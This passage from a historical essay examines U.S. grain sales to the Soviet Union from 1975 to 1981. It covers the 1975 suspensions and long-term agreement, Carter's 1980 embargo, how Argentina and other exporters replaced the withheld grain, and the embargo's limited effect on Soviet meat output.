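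Meany and his colleagues asked why half a dozen private companies should control the nation's grain when they had to deal with a state monopoly. They suggested a government board like Canada's, which would act as the country's single seller. The staff assessment that Seidman sent to Ford argued against this. Canadian farmers had to sell through their board and at times could deliver only half their crop. The Canadian board could also follow American prices, but an American board would set the world price, so its mistakes would cost far more. Ford left the trade in private hands.

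On 8 September he extended the halt until mid-October, when there would be better information on the corn crop, and sent a delegation to Moscow to explore a long-term agreement. In a plan for that day's meeting, Labor Secretary John Dunlop proposed asking the dockworkers to return to work during the talks and promising to secure at least a third of the cargo for American ships. The union ended its boycott.

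Seidman's papers show how much pressure the administration thought the halt could put on Moscow. Officials expected a Soviet harvest of 170 to 175 million tons, against a planned 216 million. They thought Moscow could save about 10 million tons by drawing down its reserves and another 10 million by making poorer bread and cutting its herds. Counting the grain it had already bought, it would badly need only 4 to 9 million tons more. Only the United States still had much to sell. It grew 34 of the 48 million tons of corn available for export worldwide, and other sellers had committed most of theirs.

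Officials had badly underestimated how much grain the Soviet Union needed. The Soviet harvest was about 140 million tons, roughly 30 million below their forecast, so the officials began the negotiations with more leverage than they realised.

Eastern European purchases also weakened the halt. The Soviet Union cut its own grain exports to Eastern Europe by 2 to 3 million tons, and those countries then bought more in the West, including from the United States. In *Grain Sales to Eastern Europe and Soviet Grain Purchases* (1975), Seidman told Ford on 26 September that American companies had recently sold 330,000 tons to Poland and 100,000 to East Germany, and that the CIA had detected Soviet purchases of almost 3 million tons in small lots over a few days. The administration also halted sales to Poland for a time. In 1983 the U.S. International Trade Commission counted the Polish halt as one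 of five American restrictions on farm exports in a decade, along with the soybean ban, the two suspensions of sales to the Soviet Union and the 1980 embargo.

The suspensions of 1974 and 1975 were meant to calm American prices, and they did so reasonably well. The Agriculture Department's Economic Research Service concluded in *Embargoes, Surplus Disposal, and U.S. Agriculture* that the short restrictions of the 1970s had steadied markets and had little lasting effect on trade, prices or farm income. Total American exports barely changed, because grain that did not go to one customer went to another. But *U.S. Corn, Soybean, Wheat Exports and USSR Grain Embargo*, published by the University of Illinois's farmdoc daily, argues that four restrictions in seven years probably did more harm together than any one of them did alone, because customers learned to be wary of American supply. It acknowledges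 that this effect is hard to separate from everything else that changed. American corn and wheat exports kept growing until about 1980, so any damage from the 1974 and 1975 suspensions was slow to appear.

### Oil for grain

While the halt was in force, the administration tried to use it to obtain cheap oil. OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, had roughly quadrupled the price of oil in 1973–74, and some Americans wanted to use food as leverage in response.

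Ford discussed grain and oil with Leonid Brezhnev in Helsinki on 2 August 1975, according to notes by William Hyland of the State Department, published as *Memorandum of Conversation* (1975). Brezhnev wanted a long-term agreement and another 15 million tons of grain, on top of the 10 million he had already bought. He offered to sell about 25 million tons of oil over five years at world prices. Ford asked for a discount, and when Brezhnev asked how large, he suggested 20 to 25 percent, "pulling a figure out of my hat." Ford also asked the Soviets to see Kissinger before they went to the grain companies.

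Charles Robinson, an under secretary of state, led the detailed talks in Moscow. A lawyer on his team described them in the Federal Energy Administration's *Soviet Oil Negotiations* (1975). By the evening of 6 October the two sides had nearly finished the grain agreement and had a draft letter of intent on oil that left the price to be settled later. On 7 October, on instructions from Washington, the Americans presented a confidential side letter. It would have set the price of Soviet oil 15 percent below that of Saudi crude, and was worded to make the discount look like an allowance for transport. The Soviet negotiators rejected it outright.

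The Soviets gave several reasons for refusing to discount their oil. They said that they sold at world prices as a matter of principle, that a discount for the Americans would cause trouble with their other customers and with the oil-producing countries, and that they could sell the oil elsewhere. They also thought the demand treated them as inferiors, since the Americans offered no discount on grain and wanted a one-sided right to end the grain agreement. The lawyer believed this resentment was genuine.

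He also thought Washington had "probably exaggerated" its leverage. Other countries could send their grain to the Soviet Union, and American grain could then go to the customers those countries had stopped supplying. Seidman's papers had described the United States as the only real source of extra grain. The two views are compatible, because Seidman was describing what remained for sale that season. The Soviet Union could still persuade other countries' customers to give up their cargoes, but only by paying more and waiting longer. That gave the Americans some bargaining power in the autumn of 1975, but probably not enough to force an oil discount, which would have complicated Soviet dealings with every other oil buyer.

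The administration also made poor use of the power it had. It demanded the discount after settling the grain terms, when the Soviet side had little left to gain by giving way. Butz called his negotiator home on 8 October because the grain part was complete. On 9 October, according to the White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1975), Kissinger told Ford that the oil talks had been "a disaster." He said they could not reopen the grain terms and that farmers were pressing for sales to resume. He favoured being tough in principle, but suggested waiting no more than 30 days for the oil and then going ahead with the grain regardless. Ford agreed, but they waited less than 30 days.

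The large American harvest had made it harder for Ford to keep holding out. The wheat crop was 17 percent larger than the year before, and the corn crop was nearly 23 percent larger. Both Ford and Soviet leaders could see that a president heading into an election year could not easily tell farmers to store that grain while he bargained over oil.

A discount on Soviet oil would have saved the United States only a modest amount in any case. The letter of intent covered 200,000 barrels a day, a little over 1 percent of American consumption. At about $11 a barrel, a 15 percent discount would have saved some $120 million a year, while the grain agreement was worth about $1 billion a year in exports. When the administration announced the two documents together on 20 October, reporters asked whether the grain deal had depended on the oil. Butz replied that the discussions had been independent, although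 Kissinger and Ford had discussed on 9 October whether to break the link between the two. The governments never concluded an oil agreement.

### The terms of the agreement

The two governments signed the long-term agreement (LTA) in Moscow on 20 October 1975, and Ford lifted the suspension the same day. The agreement ran for five years from 1 October 1976 and counted purchases by "agreement year," from October to September, so its figures can differ from those for the marketing year.

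| Soviet purchases in an agreement year | Rule |
|---|---|
| First 6 million tons | The Soviet Union had to buy them, about half wheat and half corn |
| Next 2 million tons | It could buy them without asking, unless the US grain supply fell below 225 million tons |
| Above 8 million tons | The two governments had to consult first |

The Soviet Union would buy from private companies at the market price on the day of each purchase, and Washington would use its "good offices" to encourage the sales. Moscow agreed to spread its purchases over the year as evenly as possible and to use the grain at home. In return, the United States gave up much of its power to interrupt the trade by promising not to use its discretionary export controls on wheat and corn bought within the agreed amounts. Its main protection was the shortage clause, which had a low threshold of 225 million tons. Butz pointed out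 in the White House's *Press Conference of Earl Butz* (1975) that the supply had not fallen below that level in 15 years, although it had come within a million tons of it in 1974–75.

The LTA did not take effect for almost a year, so the two sides agreed that in the meantime the Soviet Union could buy up to 7 million more tons from the 1975 harvest before it had to consult. Butz said that Soviet buyers had been so thorough during the halt that they had "almost been in the retail market" in some countries, and that the United States now had about the only feed grain left.

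The Americans' main gain was steadier demand. Seidman's papers attributed 80 percent of the fluctuations in world grain trade since 1960 to the Soviet Union, which bought heavily after a bad harvest and then almost stopped. American farmers and shoppers had borne much of the cost of these swings because their market was the most open. A minimum purchase would oblige Moscow to buy in good years too, and to store some of the grain for bad ones. Ford (1975), in *Statement on the United States-Soviet Union Agreement on Grain Sales*, stressed the stable market it gave farmers. The minimum was less than 3 percent of that year's American grain crop, so the main benefit it promised farmers was regular sales.

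After two suspensions of sales in a year, the Soviet Union could count on up to 8 million tons of grain annually without seeking permission. It had made no political concession and given no discount on oil. In exchange, it had to buy 6 million tons a year even when its own harvest was good.

The arrangement worked smoothly for three years. In its 1989 study, GAO found that the Soviets made no large, unexpected purchases while the first long-term agreement (LTA) was in force. They bought at least the required minimum in almost every year, and often far more. Over seven years, including two extensions, American companies sold them about 25 million tons of wheat and 44 million tons of corn. GAO doubted that the agreement caused these sales. It described the LTAs as "in essence voluntary and unenforceable," and noted that Moscow bought less under a later agreement when American wheat cost more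 than other exporters' wheat.

The promise not to interfere had more lasting consequences than the minimum purchase. Ford's officials accepted it to settle a dispute about food prices, but it covered the first 8 million tons whatever the state of relations with Moscow, so Carter exempted that amount from the embargo in January 1980.

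## Carter's 1980 embargo: the decision and its terms

The 8-million-ton threshold in the long-term agreement did little to limit sales. *The Soviet Grain Embargo* (1981), a review by the conservative Heritage Foundation, put Soviet purchases at 6 million tons in the agreement's first year, 14.6 million in the second and 15.3 million in the third.

The Soviet harvest failed again in 1979. It came to 179 million tons, 48 million below plan and 58 million below the record 1978 crop, and the fodder crops were also poor. In February 1981 the CIA estimated that Soviet farms had been 50 to 60 million tons short of what they needed to maintain their herds and meet the 1980 livestock targets. Stocks from the previous crop came to perhaps 20 million tons.

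At the regular consultations in early October 1979, American officials offered to sell the Soviet Union up to 25 million tons of wheat and corn in the year to 30 September 1980, three times what it could buy without asking. Soviet officials indicated almost at once that they would take all of it, along with about 10 million tons of grain from other countries and 2.5 million tons of soybeans and soybean meal. The total was close to the most that Soviet ports could unload. American grain would have supplied about 11 percent of Soviet grain use that year, up from 5 percent the year before. The Soviet Union had never planned to rely so heavily on American grain. In the last week of December, its troops invaded Afghanistan.

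### The meeting of 2 January

By 2 January 1980 the CIA counted about 40,000 Soviet troops in Afghanistan. The State Department had listed many possible responses, from a military alert to barring Soviet dignitaries from the mobile lounge at Dulles airport. Grain sales were one of the list's eight economic items. The papers and minutes in the National Security Council's *SCC Meeting on Soviet Forces in Afghanistan* (1980) show how officials weighed these options.

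State Department officials noted in favour of cutting grain sales that Moscow would struggle to feed its people after a bad harvest, and that farm goods were the largest American export to the Soviet Union. They listed damage to future sales and opposition from farmers as arguments against a cut. They thought the Soviet Union needed about 35 million tons of imports and could get no more than 10 million from other countries. Under the separate heading of export controls, they warned that the Soviets were "not moved by economic considerations when important state interests are at stake," a warning that applied equally to grain.

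Carter went through the list with his advisers that afternoon. Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, who usually favoured good relations with Moscow, proposed cutting grain shipments to the 8 million tons guaranteed by the agreement. He admitted that the cost would be high, but thought the allies would not restrict their own trade otherwise. His deputy, Warren Christopher, who had just returned from consulting them in Europe, said their willingness to refuse Moscow new credit depended on what the United States did about grain.

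Vice President Walter Mondale, a former senator from the farm state of Minnesota, made the fullest case against the embargo. He said grain prices would drop at once, and that buying up the unsold grain would not help much because traders would treat government stocks as part of the market supply. He argued that selling grain was in America's interest because it made the Soviet Union spend hard currency and supported the dollar. He called any attempt to curtail food "loaded dynamite" and said he hoped the administration would not do it. As a smaller step, he suggested turning down 10 million tons he believed were still under negotiation.

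Mondale also reminded the others that they had agreed not to do things that hurt the United States. Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, answered that a government unwilling to hurt itself could not ask its allies to make sacrifices. He thought the harm to the United States would help make the embargo convincing, but he did not insist on grain and suggested that petrol rationing or a plan to resume the draft could also show sacrifice.

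During the meeting the secretary of labor sent word that the dockworkers were about to stop loading grain for the Soviet Union, as they had in 1975. Lloyd Cutler, the White House counsel, thought it better for the president to impose an embargo himself than to be forced into one by a union. Jody Powell, the press secretary, called the other measures "mighty iffy," and Brown said that without grain and the Olympics there would not be much of a package. Hamilton Jordan, the chief of staff, wished they could wait until after the Iowa caucuses, the first contest of Carter's re-election campaign, which were less than three weeks away.

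The advisers had a poor grasp of the figures. Vance said another 25 million tons had been approved beyond the guaranteed 8 million, while Brown said another 13 million. Brown put the sales at stake at about $5 billion, more than twice the value Carter later reported to Congress. Carter said only the United States had corn, although Argentina also exported it and would harvest its next crop in April. No one from the Agriculture Department was on the list of participants, and Jordan said he would be more comfortable if Bob Bergland, the secretary of agriculture, explained the details before they decided.

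Carter told the January 2 NSC meeting he was convinced that no American action would get the Soviets out of Afghanistan, but that the response would influence Soviet behaviour for the next ten to twenty years. By the end he was inclined to impose the embargo as a signal, but he wanted another discussion the next morning. He had already asked Mondale, Cutler and his domestic policy adviser, Stuart Eizenstat, for a paper on curtailing grain and industrial shipments. The decision was still formally open. Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, recorded 26 decisions in *Results of the NSC Meeting, January 2, 1980* (Brzezinski, 1980), and a cut in grain sales was not among them.

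Carter announced the embargo on television two days later. In his *Address by President Carter to the Nation*, he said the world could not let the Soviet Union commit this act "with impunity." In the Miller Center's text of the speech, he promised not to deliver the 17 million tons of grain the Soviet Union had ordered beyond what the United States had committed to sell, and said this grain was not meant for people to eat. He also halted licences for high technology and restricted Soviet fishing in American waters. The administration deferred the SALT II arms treaty and later pressed for a boycott of the Moscow Olympics.

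### Two forecasts of the loss of meat

Because most of the grain was for animals, the embargo would hurt the Soviet Union by reducing its meat supply. A CIA study reportedly forecast a 20 percent fall in Soviet meat consumption if the other exporters cooperated fully. An Agriculture Department analysis put the fall at 2 to 4 percent, but it probably did not reach the people making the decision.

A 20 percent fall in meat output is hard to believe, even if the other exporters had cooperated fully and the Soviet Union had found no replacement for the American grain. In March 1980 the CIA calculated that withholding 19 million tons, without replacement, would reduce Soviet meat output by at most 1.4 million tons, or about 9 percent. (The figure is 19 million instead of 17 million because it covers the calendar year 1980.) At that rate, a 20 percent fall would require a loss of about 42 million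 tons of grain, more than the 38 million the Soviet Union was planning to import from all countries combined.

The March study's results were close to the Agriculture Department's range. The analysts assumed that Soviet buyers would find between 5 and 9 million tons of replacement grain in 1980, and they also projected what would happen if the buyers found almost none. The table shows their projections in millions of tons.

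| Replacement grain | Net loss of grain | Meat output if meat bears the whole loss | Meat output if milk and other products share it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No embargo | 0 | 15.6 | 15.6 |
| 9 | 10 | 15.2 | 15.4 |
| 5 | 14 | 15.1 | 15.3 |
| About 1 | 18 | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Even in the worst case, the embargo would reduce meat output by less than 5 percent. Grain made up only about a third of what Soviet animals ate, so farms could stretch other feed. They could also slaughter animals early, which would put more meat in the shops in 1980 but leave smaller herds later. The analysts estimated that each million tons of grain lost as feed would reduce meat output by about 40,000 tons, roughly half the loss implied by feeding standards alone.

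The analysts also assumed that the 1980 harvest would be average, at about 220 million tons, and that Soviet farms would reduce their herds. The harvest was only 189 million tons. If Moscow tried to keep its herds intact, the analysts expected meat output to fall 4 percent from the 1979 level instead of 2 percent.

The embargo's effect also depended on whether other exporters cooperated. In January the CIA and the Agriculture Department had estimated that the Soviet Union could replace 6 to 9 million of the 17 million tons if they did, and 12 to 15 million if they did not. Assuming that each million tons of grain yielded 40,000 tons of meat, the Soviet Union would lose 2 to 3 percent of its meat if they cooperated and about 1 percent if they did not.

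These estimates were less favourable to an embargo than the State Department's options paper, which Carter's advisers had before them on 2 January. That paper put the limit on Soviet purchases from other countries at 10 million tons. Moscow already planned to buy that much from them, so the paper left no room for replacement supply.

A 20 percent cut would have threatened the meat programme that Brezhnev's promises depended on, and might have given Moscow a reason to bargain, whereas a cut of 2 to 4 percent meant somewhat longer queues. The difference may have mattered less to Carter than it seems, because he wanted the embargo as a signal and did not expect it to bring about a withdrawal. But an accurate forecast would have strengthened Mondale's argument that the United States was about to pay a great deal for a small effect.

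### What the embargo covered

The Commerce Department's rules took effect on 7 January. These were the main terms:

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Grain stopped | 17 million tons, about 13 million of corn and 4 million of wheat |
| Grain still allowed | 8 million tons of wheat and corn in each agreement year |
| Other farm goods stopped | Soybeans and soybean meal, sorghum, seeds, meat, poultry, dairy products and some animal fats |
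| Licences | Exporters needed a government licence to ship grain or any other listed product to the Soviet Union |
| Resale | Nobody could sell the Soviet Union American grain through a third country, beyond the 8 million tons |
| Goods processed abroad | Foreign factories could not sell it products made from American crops, such as soybean meal |
| Foreign grain | American companies could not sell it grain grown in other countries; the government dropped this rule in June 1980 |

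The 17 million tons were worth about $2.3 billion. Including soybeans and other products, the government stopped about 18 million tons of farm goods, according to GAO's *Lessons To Be Learned From Offsetting the Impact of the Soviet Grain Sales Suspension* (1981). It promised to protect farmers from falling prices. The first list of controlled products was broad because officials wanted to stop anything significant quickly and remove unimportant items later. Heritage found that the list even included shrimp, as a substitute for meat. The Commerce and Agriculture Departments had to approve each licence jointly, and by January 1981 they had apparently granted none. On 25 February 1980 the administration also stopped sales of phosphates, which Soviet farms used as fertiliser.

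About 5 million of the 8 million tons still allowed had left American ports by the end of December 1979. Exporters had until 1 April 1980 to ship the other 3 million. Dockworkers in some ports refused to load even this grain until a federal court upheld an order requiring New Orleans dockworkers to load it. In May, Bergland confirmed that the Soviet Union could buy another 6 to 8 million tons in the agreement year starting that October.

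Mixing agreement years and marketing years has made the terms look weaker than they were. Heritage described a large loophole, saying the administration let the Soviet Union take 7 million tons ordered in earlier agreement years but not yet shipped. Shipping figures contradict this. The United States exported about 15 million tons to the Soviet Union in the marketing year that ended in June 1980, and just over 8 million in the agreement year that ended in September. Most of the 7-million-ton difference is grain shipped between July and September 1979, months before the invasion.

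The two rules that reached beyond American territory were harder to enforce. Carter's administration acknowledged to Congress that grain is fungible, which made its final destination difficult to control. Officials could refuse a licence for corn bound for Odessa, but could not easily tell whether corn shipped to a European port had replaced other corn that then went to the Soviet Union.

The rule on foreign grain kept the trading companies from filling Soviet orders with their supplies from other countries. Cochrane (1980), in *The Partial Suspension of Grain Sales to the USSR*, described the restriction as an informal control. On 18 June 1980 the government told the companies that the rule no longer applied. From then on, American companies could lawfully sell Argentine corn to the Soviet Union while the United States was still withholding American corn.

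### The legal basis

Carter acted under the Export Administration Act of 1979, which was only a few months old. State Department officials had warned in their options paper that the act severely limited the use of export controls for foreign policy. *Shipments of Agricultural Commodities to the Soviet Union* (Carter, 1980), his report to Congress of 21 January, shows how he met the act's requirements.

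The Act discouraged presidents from restricting goods that a buyer could easily get from other countries, which was a problem for a grain embargo. It allowed an exception if the president found that not restricting the goods would harm foreign policy or national security, and Carter made that finding. He also declared, as the Act required, that other means would not serve American interests as well as the embargo would. He told Congress that the other major suppliers would cooperate substantially, although Argentina had refused on 12 January to promise any restraint.

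Carter based the embargo on both foreign policy and national security grounds. According to Heritage, the president could restrict exports alone on national security grounds but needed the consent of Congress to do so on foreign policy grounds. Congress had 30 days to overturn the embargo and did not.

Carter's national security argument for the embargo was strained, and foreign policy described his reasons much better. He reported that the withheld goods made a significant contribution to Soviet "military potential," but he had just told the public that the grain was for animal feed. Feed could strengthen an army only indirectly, by freeing money and labour for other uses.

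The 1975 promise not to interfere with the first 8 million tons also limited what Carter could do. At the 2 January meeting, Eizenstat was unsure whether the additional sales the government had approved in October had the same protection, but Vance thought they did not. The administration acted on Vance's view and cancelled the additional sales without breaking the 1975 agreement.

### Several aims and no condition for lifting it

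The administration's public and private reasons for the embargo covered all four aims of a trade restriction. Carter's report to Congress stressed punishment and signalling, describing the embargo as a way to make Soviet leaders pay "a significant price" and to show that they could not carry on business as usual. The argument about military strength concerned denial. Coercion appeared mainly as a hope. *Foreign Policy/National Security Developments* (Clift 1980), a set of papers that an aide prepared for Mondale, includes draft letters from Carter to Margaret Thatcher and other allied leaders. In the drafts, Carter hopes that the measures will hasten a Soviet withdrawal and says that at the very least they should deter further moves toward Pakistan, Iran or the Persian Gulf.

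The same drafts stated that the long-term purpose was to influence Soviet behaviour, not to punish for its own sake, and that Washington should hold out the prospect of better relations. But Carter never specified what Moscow had to do to have the embargo lifted. Withdrawal from Afghanistan was the obvious condition, and the draft letter to the French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, applied it to the Olympics, stating that Moscow should not host the Games "as long as their military forces remain in Afghanistan." Neither the letter nor the report to Congress attached such a condition to grain.

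The administration had a practical reason not to say what would end the embargo. Carter did not believe that the embargo would get Soviet troops out, and Brzezinski had written to him in early January that the United States could not force them to leave. If the administration had made withdrawal the condition, it would have had to keep the embargo indefinitely or back down in embarrassment. But Moscow also had no partial step, such as promising to stay out of Pakistan, that it could take in return for some of the grain.

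After Reagan lifted the embargo, Malcolm Toon, who had been ambassador in Moscow until 1979, complained that people in Washington had misunderstood its purpose. According to *Reagan's grain decision still mystifies*, a 1981 press report in Papers Past, he said the aim had been to tell the Soviets that business could not go on as usual, and never to get them out of Afghanistan. The minutes of 2 January 1980 largely support him, but Carter's government never decided how long the embargo had to last to send that message. On 2 January 1981, less than three weeks before he left office, Carter extended the embargo for another year.

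## How other exporters filled the gap

On 12 January 1980, eight days after Carter announced the embargo, American officials met representatives of Argentina, Canada, Australia and the European Community in Washington. Government forecasters had estimated that the Soviet Union could obtain about 6 million tons more in replacement supplies if these exporters did not cooperate.

The other exporters promised less than Washington wanted. According to the CIA's February 1981 assessment, none of them agreed to reduce its sales to Moscow. Canada, Australia and the European Community said only that they would not "directly or indirectly replace" the American grain, according to the wording Cochrane recorded, and Argentina dissented even from that. In return, the United States promised not to increase its sales in the other exporters' traditional markets. Nobody discussed soybeans, soybean meal or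 meat, so the pledges did not cover them. All the exporters, including Argentina, did agree to share information about their sales.

Other exporters' promises not to replace American grain meant little because the governments never agreed on how much each exporter would have sold anyway. When American officials later pressed for ceilings in tons, they got only an assurance that sales would stay at "traditional or historic levels." In practice, this allowed sales as large as in any previous year, or larger. Australia sold the Soviet Union 600,000 tons in the agreement year before the embargo and 4.4 million in the next. Even the roughly 3 million tons that the CIA had expected Australia to sell without an embargo would have exceeded traditional levels.

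### Why Argentina refused

Argentina's military junta was fiercely anti-communist, used the fight against communism to justify killing its opponents at home, and condemned the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. But its economy minister, José Alfredo Martínez de Hoz, later said the government did not think economic sanctions were a suitable way to punish another country in those circumstances (Ross 2018, *Human Rights and Economic Policy Under the Argentine Military Dictatorship*).

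Martínez de Hoz also had more practical reasons for staying out of the embargo. *Controversial Issues*, a page on his official website, draws on an interview he gave to the journalist who had run the Soviet news agency TASS in Buenos Aires. He said that he had only just freed the grain trade from state control and that an embargo would have contradicted this. He also thought it would not work, because exporters could declare one destination and send the ship to Russia. His main complaint was that the embargo was unfair, since most of the grain Carter had withheld was corn, which mattered a great deal to Argentina, while Canada and Australia had none to export. He told the Americans that he would consider joining if the Europeans also stopped selling technology to Moscow. The website exists to defend his record, but his argument about corn was sound.

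Relations between the United States and Argentina were already bad. Carter had made Argentina a main target of his human rights policy. By August 1978 the US Export-Import Bank had refused $683 million in loans for exports to Argentina, and that year Congress halted military aid and arms sales. Between 1977 and 1980 the United States opposed or abstained on 23 loans to Argentina from international lenders. Mondale, who argued against the embargo in January 1980, had negotiated with the junta's president, Jorge Videla, in Rome in September 1978. Washington restored a $270 million loan for a dam, and Videla let in human rights inspectors. In *From Condemnation to Conformity*, a thesis on American policy toward the junta, Gilbert treats Argentina's refusal to join the embargo as the culmination of this hostility.

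Argentina's commercial reasons for refusing to join the embargo would probably have been enough without its human rights dispute with Washington. The junta signed 99 economic agreements with other countries while in power, 30 of them with the Soviet bloc, China or Cuba, so it was used to keeping trade apart from ideology. The dispute mattered mainly because Washington had already stopped arms sales and opposed loans to Argentina, which left it with little to threaten.

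American officials spent much of 1980 trying to repair the damage. The Department of Defense's *Talking Paper for the Secretary of Defense* noted that Argentina, the world's fourth-largest grain exporter, had publicly refused to take part. To limit Soviet influence, it recommended steps to improve relations "while it is still possible." On 30 September Edmund Muskie, who had succeeded Vance as secretary of state, met the Argentine foreign minister in New York. The State Department's *Telegram From Secretary of State Muskie's Delegation to the Department of State* (1980) records that the minister complained at length about a human rights report and efforts to make his country a public target.

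In the summer of 1980 Argentina and the Soviet Union signed a contract under which the Soviet Union would buy 4 million tons of corn and sorghum and 500,000 tons of soybeans a year from 1981 to 1985. *Grain deal helps Soviets edge out US as Argentina's top trade partner*, published in the Christian Science Monitor in October 1981, reported that the Soviet Union had passed the United States as Argentina's best customer in 1980. Ross puts the Soviet share of Argentina's grain exports in 1981 at about 80 percent. The contract outlasted the embargo and gave the Soviet Union a supplier that depended on its purchases far more than American farmers ever had.

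### How the other pledges wore away

Joe Clark's Conservative government made Canada's promise, and Pierre Trudeau's Liberals inherited it in March 1980. Canada had been the Soviet Union's main supplier in the 1960s, so its "historic levels" were high and the promise left it room to keep selling. It shipped 4.3 million tons in the agreement year, nearly 2 million more than the CIA had expected it to ship without an embargo, but it was the only major exporter that did not set a record.

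The European Community sold the Soviet Union 1.6 million tons of grain, although it had been expected to sell only 600,000. Many Western European officials doubted that economic pressure would move Moscow, and their own trade with the Soviet Union was growing. Martínez de Hoz recalled asking Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, whether he would have banned machinery exports to the Soviet Union at American request. Schmidt answered, "Over my dead body." Martínez de Hoz told the story to make a point, but it fits how the Community behaved. The Community also refused to share figures on grain passing through its northern ports, calling them commercial secrets.

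In October 1980 the pledges still seemed to Washington to be largely holding. The Christian Science Monitor's *US embargo hits grain-shy Moscow just the way Carter hoped it would* reported that every major supplier except Argentina was refusing to exceed its "historical levels," and that the Soviets were paying premium prices. But Canada, Australia and the European Community had all made new sales for the coming year by July. The article also reported that the United States was close to an agreement to sell China up to 9 million tons of grain a year.

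China had long bought grain from Canada and Australia, and both regarded the grain agreement between Washington and Beijing as a breach of the promise the Americans had made in January. The agreement also weakened American diplomats' main argument, that the embargo had to continue as a sign of disapproval, because the United States was asking its allies to give up sales on principle while competing for their customers. In November Canada announced that it would no longer limit its sales to the Soviet Union.

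The China agreement probably affected when Canada left the embargo more than why it left. The Soviet Union had just had a second bad harvest and was paying above the market price, and Argentina could sell every ton that Canada held back. Meanwhile, the United States had to find other buyers for the millions of tons it could no longer send to the Soviet Union.

Only Australia and the European Community were still holding their exports to the previous year's level, a record for both, when the CIA finished its assessment in January 1981. Australia was also short of grain, and had warned in October that drought might force it to cut shipments it had already contracted. Both planned to review their position after Reagan, who had campaigned against the embargo, took office on 20 January.

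### What the Soviet Union received

The CIA compared its pre-embargo forecast of Soviet grain imports with actual imports, shown below in millions of tons. The first three columns cover the agreement year from October 1979 to September 1980, and the last gives its forecast for the following agreement year if the embargo stayed in place.

| Supplier | Expected 1979/80 | Actual 1979/80 | Change | Forecast 1980/81 |
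|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 25.9 | 8.4 | −17.5 | 8.0 |
| Argentina | 3.0 | 6.0 | +3.0 | 10.0 |
| Australia | 3.0 | 4.4 | +1.4 | 3.5 |
| Canada | 2.4 | 4.3 | +1.9 | 6.5 |
| European Community | 0.6 | 1.6 | +1.0 | 2.1 |
| Eastern Europe | 0.9 | 1.8 | +0.9 | 1.8 |
| Others, and rerouted American grain | 0.2 | 1.1 | +0.9 | 2.2 |
| Total | 36.0 | 27.6 | −8.4 | 34.1 |

Other countries supplied about 8.6 million tons more than expected, and the CIA assumed that another 500,000 tons of American grain arrived indirectly. Together these replaced about half of the lost grain. Argentina, Canada and Australia provided nearly three-quarters of the replacement supply. The American share of Soviet grain imports fell from 75 percent in 1978/79 to 30 percent.

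The Soviet Union found about 9 million tons of replacement grain, the top of the range of 6 to 9 million that forecasters had predicted if other exporters cooperated. Without cooperation, they had predicted 12 to 15 million tons. Shortages of time and transport probably did as much as the exporters' pledges to hold the total down, since the exporters that had made pledges still increased their sales by a combined 4.3 million tons, compared with 3 million for the one that had refused.

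### Ships, prices and corn

Most of the replacement grain arrived late. Argentina harvests its corn from April, so little was available in the first months of the embargo, and Soviet buyers also had to charter different ships for different routes. By Cochrane's figures, other countries delivered 11.5 million tons in the first half of 1980, about 6 million more than expected, while American deliveries fell by 12 million, to 3.1 million.

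Port capacity limited Soviet grain imports more than it had before. The CIA had estimated that the main Soviet ports could unload about 36 million tons of grain a year, with another 2 to 4 million coming through minor ports and by rail. The estimate assumed large ships from the deepwater ports of the Gulf of Mexico. Argentina's grain ports are shallow, so carrying the same amount of grain from them took roughly twice as many ships. Soviet buyers also moved more grain through Rotterdam, Antwerp and Hamburg, where workers transferred it to small coastal vessels that then crowded the Baltic ports.

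The average ship unloading grain in Soviet ports carried 32,000 tons in 1975 and 18,100 tons in the first eleven months of 1980. The average turnaround time also rose, from 19.7 days to 21.4. The CIA's analysts concluded that these changes had reduced the ports' capacity by several million tons. They doubted that the Soviet Union could have imported much more than the 30 million tons of grain and soybeans it received that year, even if more had been available. For the winter of 1980–81, it chartered six grain ships with ice cutters for the first time to keep grain moving through the Baltic.

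Moscow paid more for the grain as well as for the shipping. The CIA described the premiums on non-American grain as high but gave no figure. According to Martínez de Hoz's website, the TASS man's book says the Soviets paid 25 percent above the market price for Argentine grain, in cash. If that is right, the extra cost was small for an oil exporter. A ton of grain cost about as much as 5 barrels of oil in 1980, so a 25 percent premium on 6 million tons was worth about 7.5 million barrels, less than a day of Soviet production.

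Corn was harder to replace than wheat because it made up most of the withheld grain and Argentina was the only other large seller. South Africa and Thailand sent about 100,000 tons each. *The grain embargo did pinch the Russians*, an April 1981 opinion piece in the Christian Science Monitor, argued that the replacement grain was mostly wheat, an expensive way to fatten cattle. This was largely true of grain from Canada, Australia and France, but less true of grain from Argentina, which had a large corn crop to sell from April 1980. Still, the CIA expected that if Washington lifted the embargo, Moscow would immediately buy several million tons of American corn and put off deliveries of Argentine wheat and perhaps sorghum. This suggests that the Soviets had been buying grain that was not their first choice.

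### American grain by other routes

Newspapers in Western Europe reported that large amounts of American grain were reaching the Soviet Union through third countries. The CIA found no evidence of this, but guessed that about 500,000 tons had gone that way, some through Romania and the rest through northern European ports. It thought a similar amount of American soybeans and soybean meal had probably passed through the northern ports as well.

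This estimate is weak because the agency itself called the tonnage undocumented, and the Community had withheld the port data needed to test it. But even if a full million tons of American grain had evaded the embargo, the Soviet loss would have been only slightly smaller, at 7.9 million tons instead of 8.4 million.

The Soviet Union could also legally replace some of the embargoed grain through Eastern Europe. As in 1975, Eastern European countries could buy more American grain and take less from the Soviet Union, and they could also send it some of their own harvest. Their grain imports rose by 3 million tons in the embargo year, to 17 million, but the CIA attributed most of the increase to poor harvests there in 1979 and thought that less than a million tons had replaced grain sent to the Soviet Union.

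The Soviet Union could get around the embargo more easily for soybeans because no exporter had promised to restrict them. By early 1981 the CIA expected Moscow to have no trouble buying 2 to 3 million tons of soybeans and meal a year, some of it originally American and resold by Western European firms.

### The effect on meat

If the Soviet Union had not made up for any of the 8.4 million tons it lost, the grain available for its animals would have fallen by about 8 percent. The CIA estimated that the lost grain was enough to produce 650,000 tons of pork, or 4 percent of the country's 1979 meat output. The government covered most of the gap from its reserves, and the grain fed to animals fell by only about 2 percent. Meat output fell by 3 percent in 1980, to 15.1 million tons.

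It is harder to say how much of that fall the embargo caused. The CIA had expected output to be flat in 1980 if American grain shipments continued, so the embargo seems to account for the whole 3 percent. But the agency's rule of thumb from March 1980, that each million tons of lost feed grain reduced meat output by about 40,000 tons, gives a loss of roughly 340,000 tons, or a little over 2 percent.

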